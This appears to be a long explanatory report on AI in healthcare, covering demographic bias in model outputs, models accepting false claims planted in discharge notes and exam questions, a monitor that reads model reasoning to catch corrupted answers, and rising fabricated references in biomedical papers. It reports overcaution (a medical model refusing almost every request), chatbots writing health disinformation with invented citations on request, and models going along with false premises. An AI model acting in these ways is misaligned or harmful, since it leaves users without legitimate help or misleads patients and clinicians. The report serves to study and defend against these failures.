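Omar and colleagues published a much larger counterfactual test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes.

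Other labels led to more intervention. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ than for the reference group. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Unneeded procedures and psychiatric referrals can also harm patients, so bias tests have to check for too much care as well as too little.

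These were recommendations, whereas Rickman studied summaries. A scribe that only records what the doctor decided has less opportunity to make this kind of error. The results matter more for products that also suggest a diagnosis or plan, and some British GPs already ask their scribes to do this. The team called its findings a snapshot of how the models behaved.

### What the 2026 tests found

Newer models did much better in a test of pain assessment. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models acute and chronic pain cases, changing the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by a name. One of the models was Gemma 3, a successor to the one in Rickman's study. Across the main study's 1,386 comparisons with a white man, no difference in pain ratings or opioid decisions remained statistically significant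 after correction for the number of tests.

The pain ratings are strong evidence of equal treatment on this task, because every average difference was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because a smaller first study of four models could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points.

The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. Depending on the model and its settings, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. A model could therefore pass a fairness test while giving every patient equally bad advice.

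Other recent results are less favourable. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models have stable sex biases, which differ from model to model. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to exam-style medical questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers, or 20.3%. The best model, Google's MedGemma 27B, changed 16.0% of its answers.

Models also change some of their answers when asked the same question again, which makes the figure of 20.3% less alarming. Young and Matthews call the rate at which this happens the noise floor, and cite a study of six models in which it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% on clinical decisions. If a model changes 20 answers in 100 when the patient's sex changes, and also 20 in 100 when a researcher repeats the question, the changes are not evidence of bias, though they are a good reason not to rely on the model.

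Even with that much noise, bias can show in the direction of the changes. If 16 of the 20 changed answers gave women less care and four gave them more, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. Rickman compared averages across many summaries, which lets random differences cancel out, so his result for Gemma doesn't depend on counting changed answers.

Young and Matthews asked for ratings and choices from a fixed list, and did not analyse the models' written explanations, so their results don't show whether Gemma 3 still writes "complex medical history" more often for men. Somebody would have to repeat Rickman's experiment on current models, using his published code, to find out. Until then, his figures for Gemma are evidence about a 2024 model and shouldn't be applied to products built on newer ones. If councils disclosed which models they use, it would be easier to tell whether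 his figures are relevant.

### Did the wording change anyone's care?

Rickman didn't show the summaries to social workers or follow what care anyone received. He acknowledges that meeting the person should correct some false impressions, but thinks it optimistic to expect this to remove the effect entirely. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which doctors who read stigmatising notes chose less aggressive treatment than doctors who read neutral ones, so wording can affect human readers. But Gemma's euphemisms were much milder than the language in those experiments, and their effect on care could be small. Missing facts are more worrying than mild wording, because a social worker who reads only the summary can't take them into account.

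Some differences in how a model treats men and women are also medically correct. A doctor should consider pregnancy in a young woman with abdominal pain but not in a man, so a model that gave both the same list of diagnoses would be wrong. This objection is much weaker against Rickman's study, because he removed the records in which sex obviously mattered and asked only for summaries. There is no medical reason for a summary to mention a chest infection if the patient is a man but omit it if the patient is a woman.

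Letting the model decide when sex matters would be unwise. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) told models to act as a woman, as a man or as neither, then gave them difficult cases from a medical journal. Most models' diagnoses stayed fairly consistent, but every model's judgement of whether the patient's gender was relevant varied substantially with the gender the model had been assigned. Clinicians should decide in advance which differences are acceptable in each test case.

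### Testing for bias before buying

Ontario gave bias controls 2% of the points when it approved its scribes, and asked for no test results. A useful test would have to run the actual product with the settings clinicians will use. Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration separately. They also recommend using several names for each group, since a model may react to one particular name.

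The buyer of a tool that summarises records could use Rickman's method and extend it to ethnicity, disability and other characteristics. Some records should contain stigmatising phrases, to show whether the tool repeats them as fact. The buyer should also run unchanged records more than once to measure how much the summaries vary by chance. Reviewers who don't know which version of a record was summarised could then list the important needs that each summary omits. Counting these omissions would be more informative than a sentiment score.

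Such a test needs many more cases than the two recordings Ontario used. Suppose that only the woman's summary omits an important need in 12% of pairs, and only the man's does in 8%. A buyer would need about 980 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias, by the standard formula for paired proportions. Software can generate the summaries cheaply, but reviewing them would be expensive, which is another reason to test centrally.

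Testing a scribe also requires audio. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, call for medical recordings that represent real patients and clinicians, and for measures beyond the word error rate. The recordings of a shared script should cover dialects and speech impairments as well as different accents, and some visits should include an interpreter or a relative. When comparing the notes, the buyer should treat a lost "not" or a wrong drug as more serious than a missing "um".

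The buyer also needs to decide in advance the largest difference it will accept, and reject products that exceed it. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small test will rarely find one. Young and Matthews avoided this problem for pain ratings by checking whether the plausible range of each difference fell within a fixed margin.

A council could test whether a difference in wording matters by giving social workers the paired summaries and asking how many hours of care they would allocate. Each worker would see only one version of any person. Gemma's choice of words would be a minor flaw if men and women received the same hours, but any shortfall for women would give the council a rough estimate of the care they were losing because of the summaries.

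## A false recommendation planted in discharge notes

A summary can match the record exactly and still mislead, because the record may be wrong. Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026 how often language models fail to flag a false medical claim in the text they read. In one case, the researchers added advice to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms" to the discharge note of a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted this as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Milk doesn't stop bleeding, and a patient who relies on it may wait too long before going back to hospital.

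### How the test worked

The false claims came from three sources. Two physicians took real discharge notes from an American intensive care database and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. Physicians also chose 140 health myths from more than 760 Reddit posts, and the team added 300 short simulated cases.

In *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, researchers asked each model in neutral terms to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information in the text. They then repeated the request in ten other framings, each built around a logical fallacy such as an appeal to popularity. Each time, the model had to state whether the text contained misinformation and whether it contained a fallacy.

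The reported size of the study varies by source. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20 models and the same number of prompts. The journal's own comment on the study, reposted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, so these are the figures to use. The press release's title for the paper also differs slightly from the published one, so its numbers may come from an earlier draft.

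### How often the models accepted false claims

With the neutral request, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports a rate of 46.1% for discharge notes, 8.9% for Reddit myths, and a similarly low rate for the simulated cases. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of sources, and the discharge-note rate is more relevant to software that summarises hospital records. Even that rate may be too low, because the request included an instruction to look for errors. Summarising software often has no such instruction and would probably flag fewer false claims.

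Most of the ten framings lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Acceptance fell most, to about one in eight, with the appeal to popularity, a statement that many people supported the claim. It rose slightly, to 35%, when the prompt included a senior clinician's endorsement of the claim, and to 34% when it included a warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences, according to Science-Based Medicine. Both framings raised acceptance in the discharge notes but made little difference to the Reddit myths. In the simulated cases, the senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance, and circular reasoning raised it a little.

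So a senior doctor's endorsement added only three percentage points overall, while the gap between discharge notes and Reddit was 37 points.

The drop after an appeal to popularity is harder to interpret. Phrases like "many people support this" often accompany bad arguments, so they may help a model recognise a false claim, but they may also make it reject true ones. All the prompts contained misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, so a model that called everything false would have scored perfectly. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every request. The models also reported fallacies in up to 62% of the neutral prompts, which suggests that some object too readily.

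### Why clinical wording raises acceptance

Language models learn from text in which a claim's style is often related to its accuracy. Instructions in medical documents are mostly correct and rarely come with a rebuttal, while health myths usually appear in everyday language, often beside an explanation of why they are wrong. A false instruction in a doctor's style therefore resembles text that is usually true. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Omar and colleagues could examine only the models' answers.

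*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports that models repeated unsupported medical claims more often when a larger share of the relevant training documents endorsed them. This share predicted repetition better than the number of documents did. The wording of the question also mattered. All the models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but two older ones gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them. Training models to be helpful may add to the problem. *When helpfulness backfires* argues that too much emphasis on helpfulness can make a model go along with a request based on a false premise.

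Style probably doesn't explain the whole gap between discharge notes and Reddit, because the claims also differed. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, so the models may have learned from articles debunking them. The physicians' inventions included advice to avoid citrus before laboratory tests, which sounds much more reasonable than the Reddit myth involving rectal garlic. A fair test of style would put the same claim into both kinds of text.

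In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) came closer to this. They took 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions and added a false sentence supporting a wrong answer. They randomly attributed the sentence to a patient, to an authority such as a guideline or discharge note, or to no source. The table shows how often five of the tested models switched to a wrong answer on questions they had first answered correctly.

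| Model | All false claims | No source | Patient | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.9% | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.4% | 73.1% | 23.2% | 80.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 65.1% | 75.4% | 38.0% | 80.9% |

False statements misled the models even without an authority's name attached. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a false statement with no source did more damage than one from an authority. Both did much more damage than claims from patients, which the models mostly disregarded. This protects the models from patients' mistakes, but it could cause harm when a patient correctly contradicts the record.

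Apart from MedGemma, these models came out in early 2026 and are much newer than GPT-4o, which accepted 10.6% of the false claims in the Mount Sinai study. GPT-5.4's higher figure doesn't mean newer models are worse, because Omar and colleagues asked the models to find errors, while Zhou and colleagues only asked them to answer the question. But better medical knowledge didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions, at 83.5%, and one of the highest rates of switching to a wrong answer. More time to reason helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly but made the Gemini models do worse.

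One weakness of the test is that exam readers are normally supposed to treat the information in a question as true, so changing the answer can be reasonable when a new "fact" is added. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 89 questions and judged that the correct answer still held after the addition in 84%, and that the added sentence was clearly false in 73%.

A reader may not be able to tell when a false claim has changed a model's answer. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) used 8,627 of the same questions to compare made-up evidence with a bare assertion that a particular answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the false answer 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% after the assertion. In a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of its responses didn't mention the assertion.

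### Why models tuned for medicine did worse

According to the journal's comment, the medically tuned models in the Mount Sinai study did consistently worse than the general ones. This is surprising, because a model with more medical training should be better at recognising bad medical advice.

Size may be part of the reason. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Developers often build medical models from small general ones, which hospitals can run on their own computers. There were exceptions, such as the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B, which accepted the fewest false claims of any model that answered.

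Medical tuning may also do some harm. It often uses exam questions and clinical notes, which teach a model to build on the information it receives but give it little practice in disputing it. Further training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. The study didn't test either explanation.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that medical tuning isn't the main problem. MedGemma 27B did somewhat worse than Gemma 4 26B, a newer general model, but Qwen3.6-27B, another general model, switched to wrong answers exactly as often as MedGemma. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a medical model is safer or less safe than a general one without testing it.

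### How one false line could spread

Suppose the cold milk advice stays in a patient's discharge note. A month later, software at the family doctor's practice includes it in a summary of the record. Using the summary, the doctor writes in a referral letter that the patient takes cold milk for his symptoms. After the appointment, the specialist's software turns the correspondence into plain-language instructions, and the patient reads that he should drink cold milk if the symptoms return. A later reader may take the summary, letter and instructions as three separate confirmations, although they all repeat the mistake in the discharge note.

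Researchers have observed parts of this sequence but not the whole. In the Mount Sinai study, models often failed to flag the false line, but their task was only to state whether the text contained an error, so the study didn't test whether they would copy the line into a summary. Copying seems likely because a summary is supposed to reflect the record, though a short summary might leave the line out.

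The closest direct evidence that models copy errors comes from *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated visits. Interpreters made ten mistakes with the patient's words. One AI scribe carried eight of them into its notes, and the other carried all ten. A scribe that receives only the wrong version has little chance of detecting the error, and the same is true of a model given only a faulty summary.

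Copying text from one record to the next was a problem before language models. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite 2017 research on how clinicians copy text between notes, a practice that can make a mistaken diagnosis look like confirmed history. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* warns that AI summaries of records can also drop words that express uncertainty or timing, so that "possible" heart disease becomes heart disease.

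A case in London shows that a false entry can affect a real patient's care. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a man who was invited to diabetic screening although he didn't have diabetes. A summary by Annie, a tool from Anima Health, had wrongly listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, along with an invented hospital address. A nurse questioned the diagnosis when he came for a routine blood test, according to Patient Safety Learning, and he later found the entry in his full record. The software introduced this error instead of copying it, but the later steps are the same, with a false statement entering the record and somebody acting on it. The patient's own account was correct, and patients' accounts are a kind of source that the models in Zhou and colleagues' test mostly disregarded.

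The last step, from a letter to a patient's instructions, is still an inference. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found that a language model added clinically relevant errors when it rewrote psychiatric notes in everyday language. That is a reason to check such instructions, but it doesn't show how often a model would keep an error already in the note. Omar and colleagues didn't study harm to patients.

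One experiment suggests that the usual quality scores could miss this kind of error. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers gave language models summaries that another model had distorted, and compared the results with those from neutrally reworded summaries. Scores for the whole document barely differed between the two. The distortions may have had little effect, or one wrong diagnosis may be too small a part of a long document to lower its score.

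AI scribes could also reduce copying, because they write from the current conversation instead of earlier notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted emergency notes, although the researchers didn't check whether the notes were accurate. Tools that write from the existing record don't have this advantage. Chelsea and Westminster, a London hospital trust, has used one to help write discharge summaries since August 2025, and a national rollout is planned. Doctors' organisations want more evidence of its safety first, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool*.

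### Warnings, searches and better tests

The simplest defence is a sentence in the model's instructions warning that the text may contain errors. In an August 2025 study, the Mount Sinai group gave six models 300 cases, each containing one invented test, symptom or disease. Without a warning, models elaborated on the invented detail in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025). ScienceBlog's *AI Chatbots Often Spread Medical Falsehoods, Study Finds* (2025) reports that a one-line warning nearly halved these errors.

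Warnings also reduced errors in newer models, but many remained. Zhou and colleagues tested a warning on three models, and the rate of switching from a correct answer to a wrong one fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on these questions was 63.8% without the warning, so it still gave up about half of its correct answers with it.

Another study led by Mount Sinai, published in September 2026, tested whether models obey unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that a safety reminder reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% and helped 19 of 20 models. According to the preprint, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, models did worst when the prompt invoked authority or promised that someone else would take responsibility. Without the reminder, even neutral prompts led to harmful choices in at least 14% of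 runs, so social pressure explains only a small part of the problem.

Giving a model web search can work much better. On Zhou and colleagues' hardest questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a wrong answer 81.5% of the time without search and 16.1% with it. The 81.5% comes from only 27 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still switched 40.7% of the time with search.

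A search can show that milk doesn't treat a bleeding oesophagus, but checking whether a particular patient has diabetes requires the original test result or the patient. Marking which entries came from software also helps. The London patient could trace his false diagnosis because the record labelled the summary as "generated by Annie AI".

A second model can also look for signs that a false claim influenced the first. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, such a monitor caught 78% of corrupted decisions when it could read an open model's reasoning, with false alarms on 5% of clean ones. When it could read only a model's final response, it caught at most 32%. The researchers had written the monitor's guidance using the same data, so both detection rates may be too high. The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, which rules out the more effective version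 for many products.

In a commentary on the Mount Sinai study, Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko of the University of Cambridge propose a kind of inoculation, in which developers train a model on false health claims while explicitly instructing it to produce misinformation. They expect the model to become better at rejecting such claims without that instruction. Researchers have measured the effects of warnings and search, but inoculation is still a proposal.

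Whichever defence a product uses, it shouldn't silently delete statements that look wrong. If a hospital told a patient to drink cold milk, the next doctor needs to know, so the summary should keep the advice and flag it. Omar suggests that hospitals use his team's dataset to measure how often a model passes on a false claim, and whether newer versions do so less. To test a summarising tool, a hospital should have it summarise the altered notes, then count how many summaries repeat the false line without a flag. It should also include unaltered notes, to measure how often the tool flags correct advice.

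## Invented references in medical papers

A false reference in a journal paper should be much easier to catch than a false line in a patient's record, because anyone can search for the article it names. But Maxim Topaz, the Columbia University researcher who warned that scribes' plausible language hides omissions, nearly published one himself. He told the Chinese journalist 林 in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* (2026) that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary, and had checked the references because he knew that language models invent them. The invented reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News.

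Topaz and his colleagues then looked for such references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, they reported that 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they could check had titles matching no existing publication. The 4,046 references appeared in 2,810 papers. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of those papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

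### How the checker works

The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive at the US National Library of Medicine. Most references there have a PubMed identifier, a number unique to one article. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that the checker looked up each number and compared the article's details with the reference. If they didn't match, further filters, including a language model, screened out harmless differences such as a shortened title. The checker then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

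Suppose a reference names an article by Lee on knee pain but gives the number of an article about asthma. If any of the four databases lists Lee's article, the checker records a reference error, because the paper exists and only the number is wrong. Otherwise, the checker records a fabricated reference.

The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as invented were real. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 were real. If these errors occur at a steady rate, they make up a larger share of the low 2023 count than of later counts, so the true rise could be steeper than reported. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had validated its method on 500 records but that the letter lacked considerable detail about it.

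Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) points out that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the checker missed. It probably missed most of them, because it skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers' or the archive's software had wrongly matched many of the detected fakes to real articles. If so, the checker caught those fakes only because that software had given them a real article's identifier.

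Two other investigations produced much higher figures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of references whether or not they had an identifier. They estimate that in August 2025, 27 in 10,000 references in PubMed Central papers were invented, compared with about 1.3 per 10,000 checked references in Topaz's figures for late 2025. Zhao and colleagues' method measures how far the share of untraceable titles has risen above its level before ChatGPT, so it can't identify individual fakes. Some of those titles may be real ones that a model reworded.

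*Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, examined more than 4,000 publications from 2025 across all fields. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* that *Nature*'s staff checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one invalid reference. That is about one in 60 of all the publications examined, compared with one in 458 in Topaz's audit for the same year. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum.

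### Papers affected and references per 10,000 papers

Press reports of the audit mix the share of papers that have at least one fabricated reference with the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The second measure counts a paper with 18 fabricated references 18 times.

| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
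| The same, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter only) | 56.9 |

The reported twelvefold rise is in the rate of fabricated references, which went from about 4 per 10,000 papers to 51.3 by the end of 2025. By early 2026 the rise was about fourteenfold. The share of papers with fabricated references rose only about tenfold, because the average number in each affected paper also grew, from about 1.1 in 2023 to 1.6 in early 2026. Even then, the checker found no fabricated references in more than 99.6% of papers.

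Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had more. One of the worst was a 2025 paper on surgical techniques for diverting urine, published in a cancer journal. The checker could not trace 18 of its 30 references, though all 18 fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

### Why a language model invents a reference

A language model predicts a reference the same way it predicts any other text and, unless it has a search tool, doesn't look anything up. It may reproduce a famous paper's reference correctly, because the same words appear in thousands of reference lists. On a narrow topic it has seen fewer examples, so it relies more on the general pattern of how references look.

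Naddaf and Quill analyze an invented reference from a 2025 study. It cites a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session treatments for mental health, attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published on such treatments for teenagers, so a language model is likely to generate that name. Abel and Weisz have written papers with Schleider, and the title reuses words from the titles of their real papers. The volume number fits the journal and the year, and the page numbers are plausible for that volume. The DOI, a permanent identifier for an online publication, begins like the journal's real ones.

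A model can also garble the details of a real paper, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from inventing one. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him for a *Nature* article he had never published. The title resembled that of his 2021 preprint, a manuscript posted online before peer review. One of the dental paper's authors said that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it.

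Older chatbots often invented references. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 hallucinated 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%, counting a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. In the 2025 study that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o invented nearly 20% of 176 references, and 45% of the rest contained errors.

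A current model that finds a paper in a database and copies its entry has much less opportunity to invent a reference. But better models don't guarantee fewer invented references in published papers. If the share of models' references that are invented falls from 20% to 2% while authors take twenty times as many references from models, the number of invented references doubles.

### How far the timing points to AI

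The sharp rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release to the 100 to 200 days that a paper typically takes to go from submission to publication. This accounts for only part of the delay, because ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and 200 days later was June 2023. The explanation works better if most authors didn't start using chatbots for their papers until late 2023.

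Servers usually post preprints within days, but Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in preprints also began their steepest rise in mid-2024, so slow publication can't be the main reason for the delay. They suggest that authors started relying on AI for references once the tools could search the web and assemble reference lists.

Another weakness of Topaz's audit as evidence about the cause is that it starts in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it has no earlier years for comparison. Zhao and colleagues' data start in 2020, and the share of untraceable references stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Among preprints in physics, mathematics and computing, the share was also higher in subfields with more linguistic signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern held for individual papers.

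Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, could also have contributed. Topaz and colleagues found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references untraceable rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.018 points. This suggests that mills weren't responsible for most of the rise, since one might expect them to produce many papers full of fakes. It isn't conclusive, because a mill can also produce a paper with a single fake.

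AI is therefore very probably the main cause, although Topaz says his study doesn't establish a cause. Nobody knows how much of the rise comes from carelessness and how much from fraud, partly because paper mills use language models too.

### Reviews and clinical guidelines

Review articles, which summarise earlier research, had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz notes that reviews have longer reference lists, so they could have more fakes per paper without having more per reference. The 57% difference may therefore be poor evidence of how carefully people write reviews. It matters mainly because committees that write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

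Suppose a review states that a surgical join leaks in 3% of patients and cites a paper that doesn't exist. A guideline committee repeats the figure, and a surgeon quotes it to a patient who is deciding whether to have the operation. The figure could be right, but nobody can trace it to any patients. Invented references are less likely to distort a calculation that pools the results of several trials, because the reviewers need each trial's data and would notice that the paper was missing.

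Topaz told MedPage Today that his team is now finding fabricated references in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines, but he didn't name a guideline. The blog Awesome Capital reposted the article as *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026). The best-documented case of unreliable research reaching guidelines involves papers that do exist, so checking whether the references were real would not have caught it. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected paper mill. Clinical guidelines, patents and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

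Policy papers have cited papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch reported at least 14 such references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, and Zhao and colleagues cite a news report about fake citations in a US government report on children's health.

### An invented disease and disinformation made to order

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screen light. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint states that the entire paper is made up.

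That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to a 2026 *Nature* report summarised in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Osmanovic Thunström said in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a peer-reviewed paper then cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

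The project was a demonstration and gives no error rate. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. She attributes the result largely to the web pages that companies use to train models. But the chatbots gave these answers within months of the first posts, and training and releasing a new model often takes longer, so some of them may have found the posts by searching the web. The preprint server has since removed both papers, which should help with searches but can't change a model already trained on them.

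The scientists who cited the preprints are harder to excuse than the chatbots, because reading either paper would have shown them it was a joke. While the preprints were online, software that checks only whether a reference exists would have accepted citations to them.

Some people want models to produce falsehoods. In a 2024 study in the *BMJ*, Menz and colleagues asked chatbots to write blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Claude 2 consistently refused, while ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 usually complied. In a 2025 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Modi and colleagues instructed five newer models to give false health answers with invented references to reputable sources. Four gave false answers to every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 40%. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are a poor guide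 to current ones. But they show that a reference to a journal can make a false claim look as if somebody has checked it.

### Rules on authorship and disclosure

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets standards that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *A. Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from being listed as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. Human authors are responsible for everything AI helped them produce and must provide full citations for quoted material. In January 2026, the committee expanded its guidance on AI and revised its section on scientific misconduct, according to ICMJE (2026).

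Most journals that mention AI have similar rules. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* covers 97 such journals. All of them prohibit AI authorship, and 96 require disclosure of AI use. In *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, 29 of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals had a policy, and 28 of the 29 required disclosure. The journals disagreed about where in the paper the disclosure belongs.

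Few authors disclose that they used AI writing tools. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers from all fields published since 2023 and found statements about their use in 76, or about 0.1%. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but for each paper with a statement, about 40 showed statistical signs of AI writing. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy.

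Disclosure rates are somewhat higher in medical journals, but still low. In *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%) had an AI-use disclosure statement. Between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors submitting to the *JAMA* and *BMJ* groups of journals disclosed AI use, according to Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026).

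Authors who don't disclose AI use haven't necessarily broken a rule. Many journals exempt grammar and spelling checks, and He and Bu's method can't distinguish a sentence that a model polished from one that it wrote. They also searched for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals collect them on a submission form. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that authors may fear reviewers will score them lower if they admit to using AI, and that journals don't explain how they treat such admissions.

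Better disclosure would help editors decide which papers to examine, but someone would still have to look up the references to find and remove the fake ones.

### Who checks the references

Several publishers now use software to check for invented references. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (2026) that automated screening at submission can pick out references that don't appear in databases. The journal rejects papers with inappropriate hallucinated references, even after initially accepting them. Kleinert also said that current tools can't always recognise realistic fakes. At Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, the software flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, but some of the flagged references are sound.

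It is unclear how many invented references journals catch. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, says that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published papers. But Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had untraceable references and were later published, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Both could be right, because the preprint study excluded papers that journals never published. Editors may reject many of the worst manuscripts and still miss the invented references in those they accept.

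Publishers also differ in how they treat the invented references they find. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Taylor & Francis returns them to the author, and usually rejects those in which problem references exceed a small proportion or undermine the whole manuscript. The preprint server arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked AI output, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

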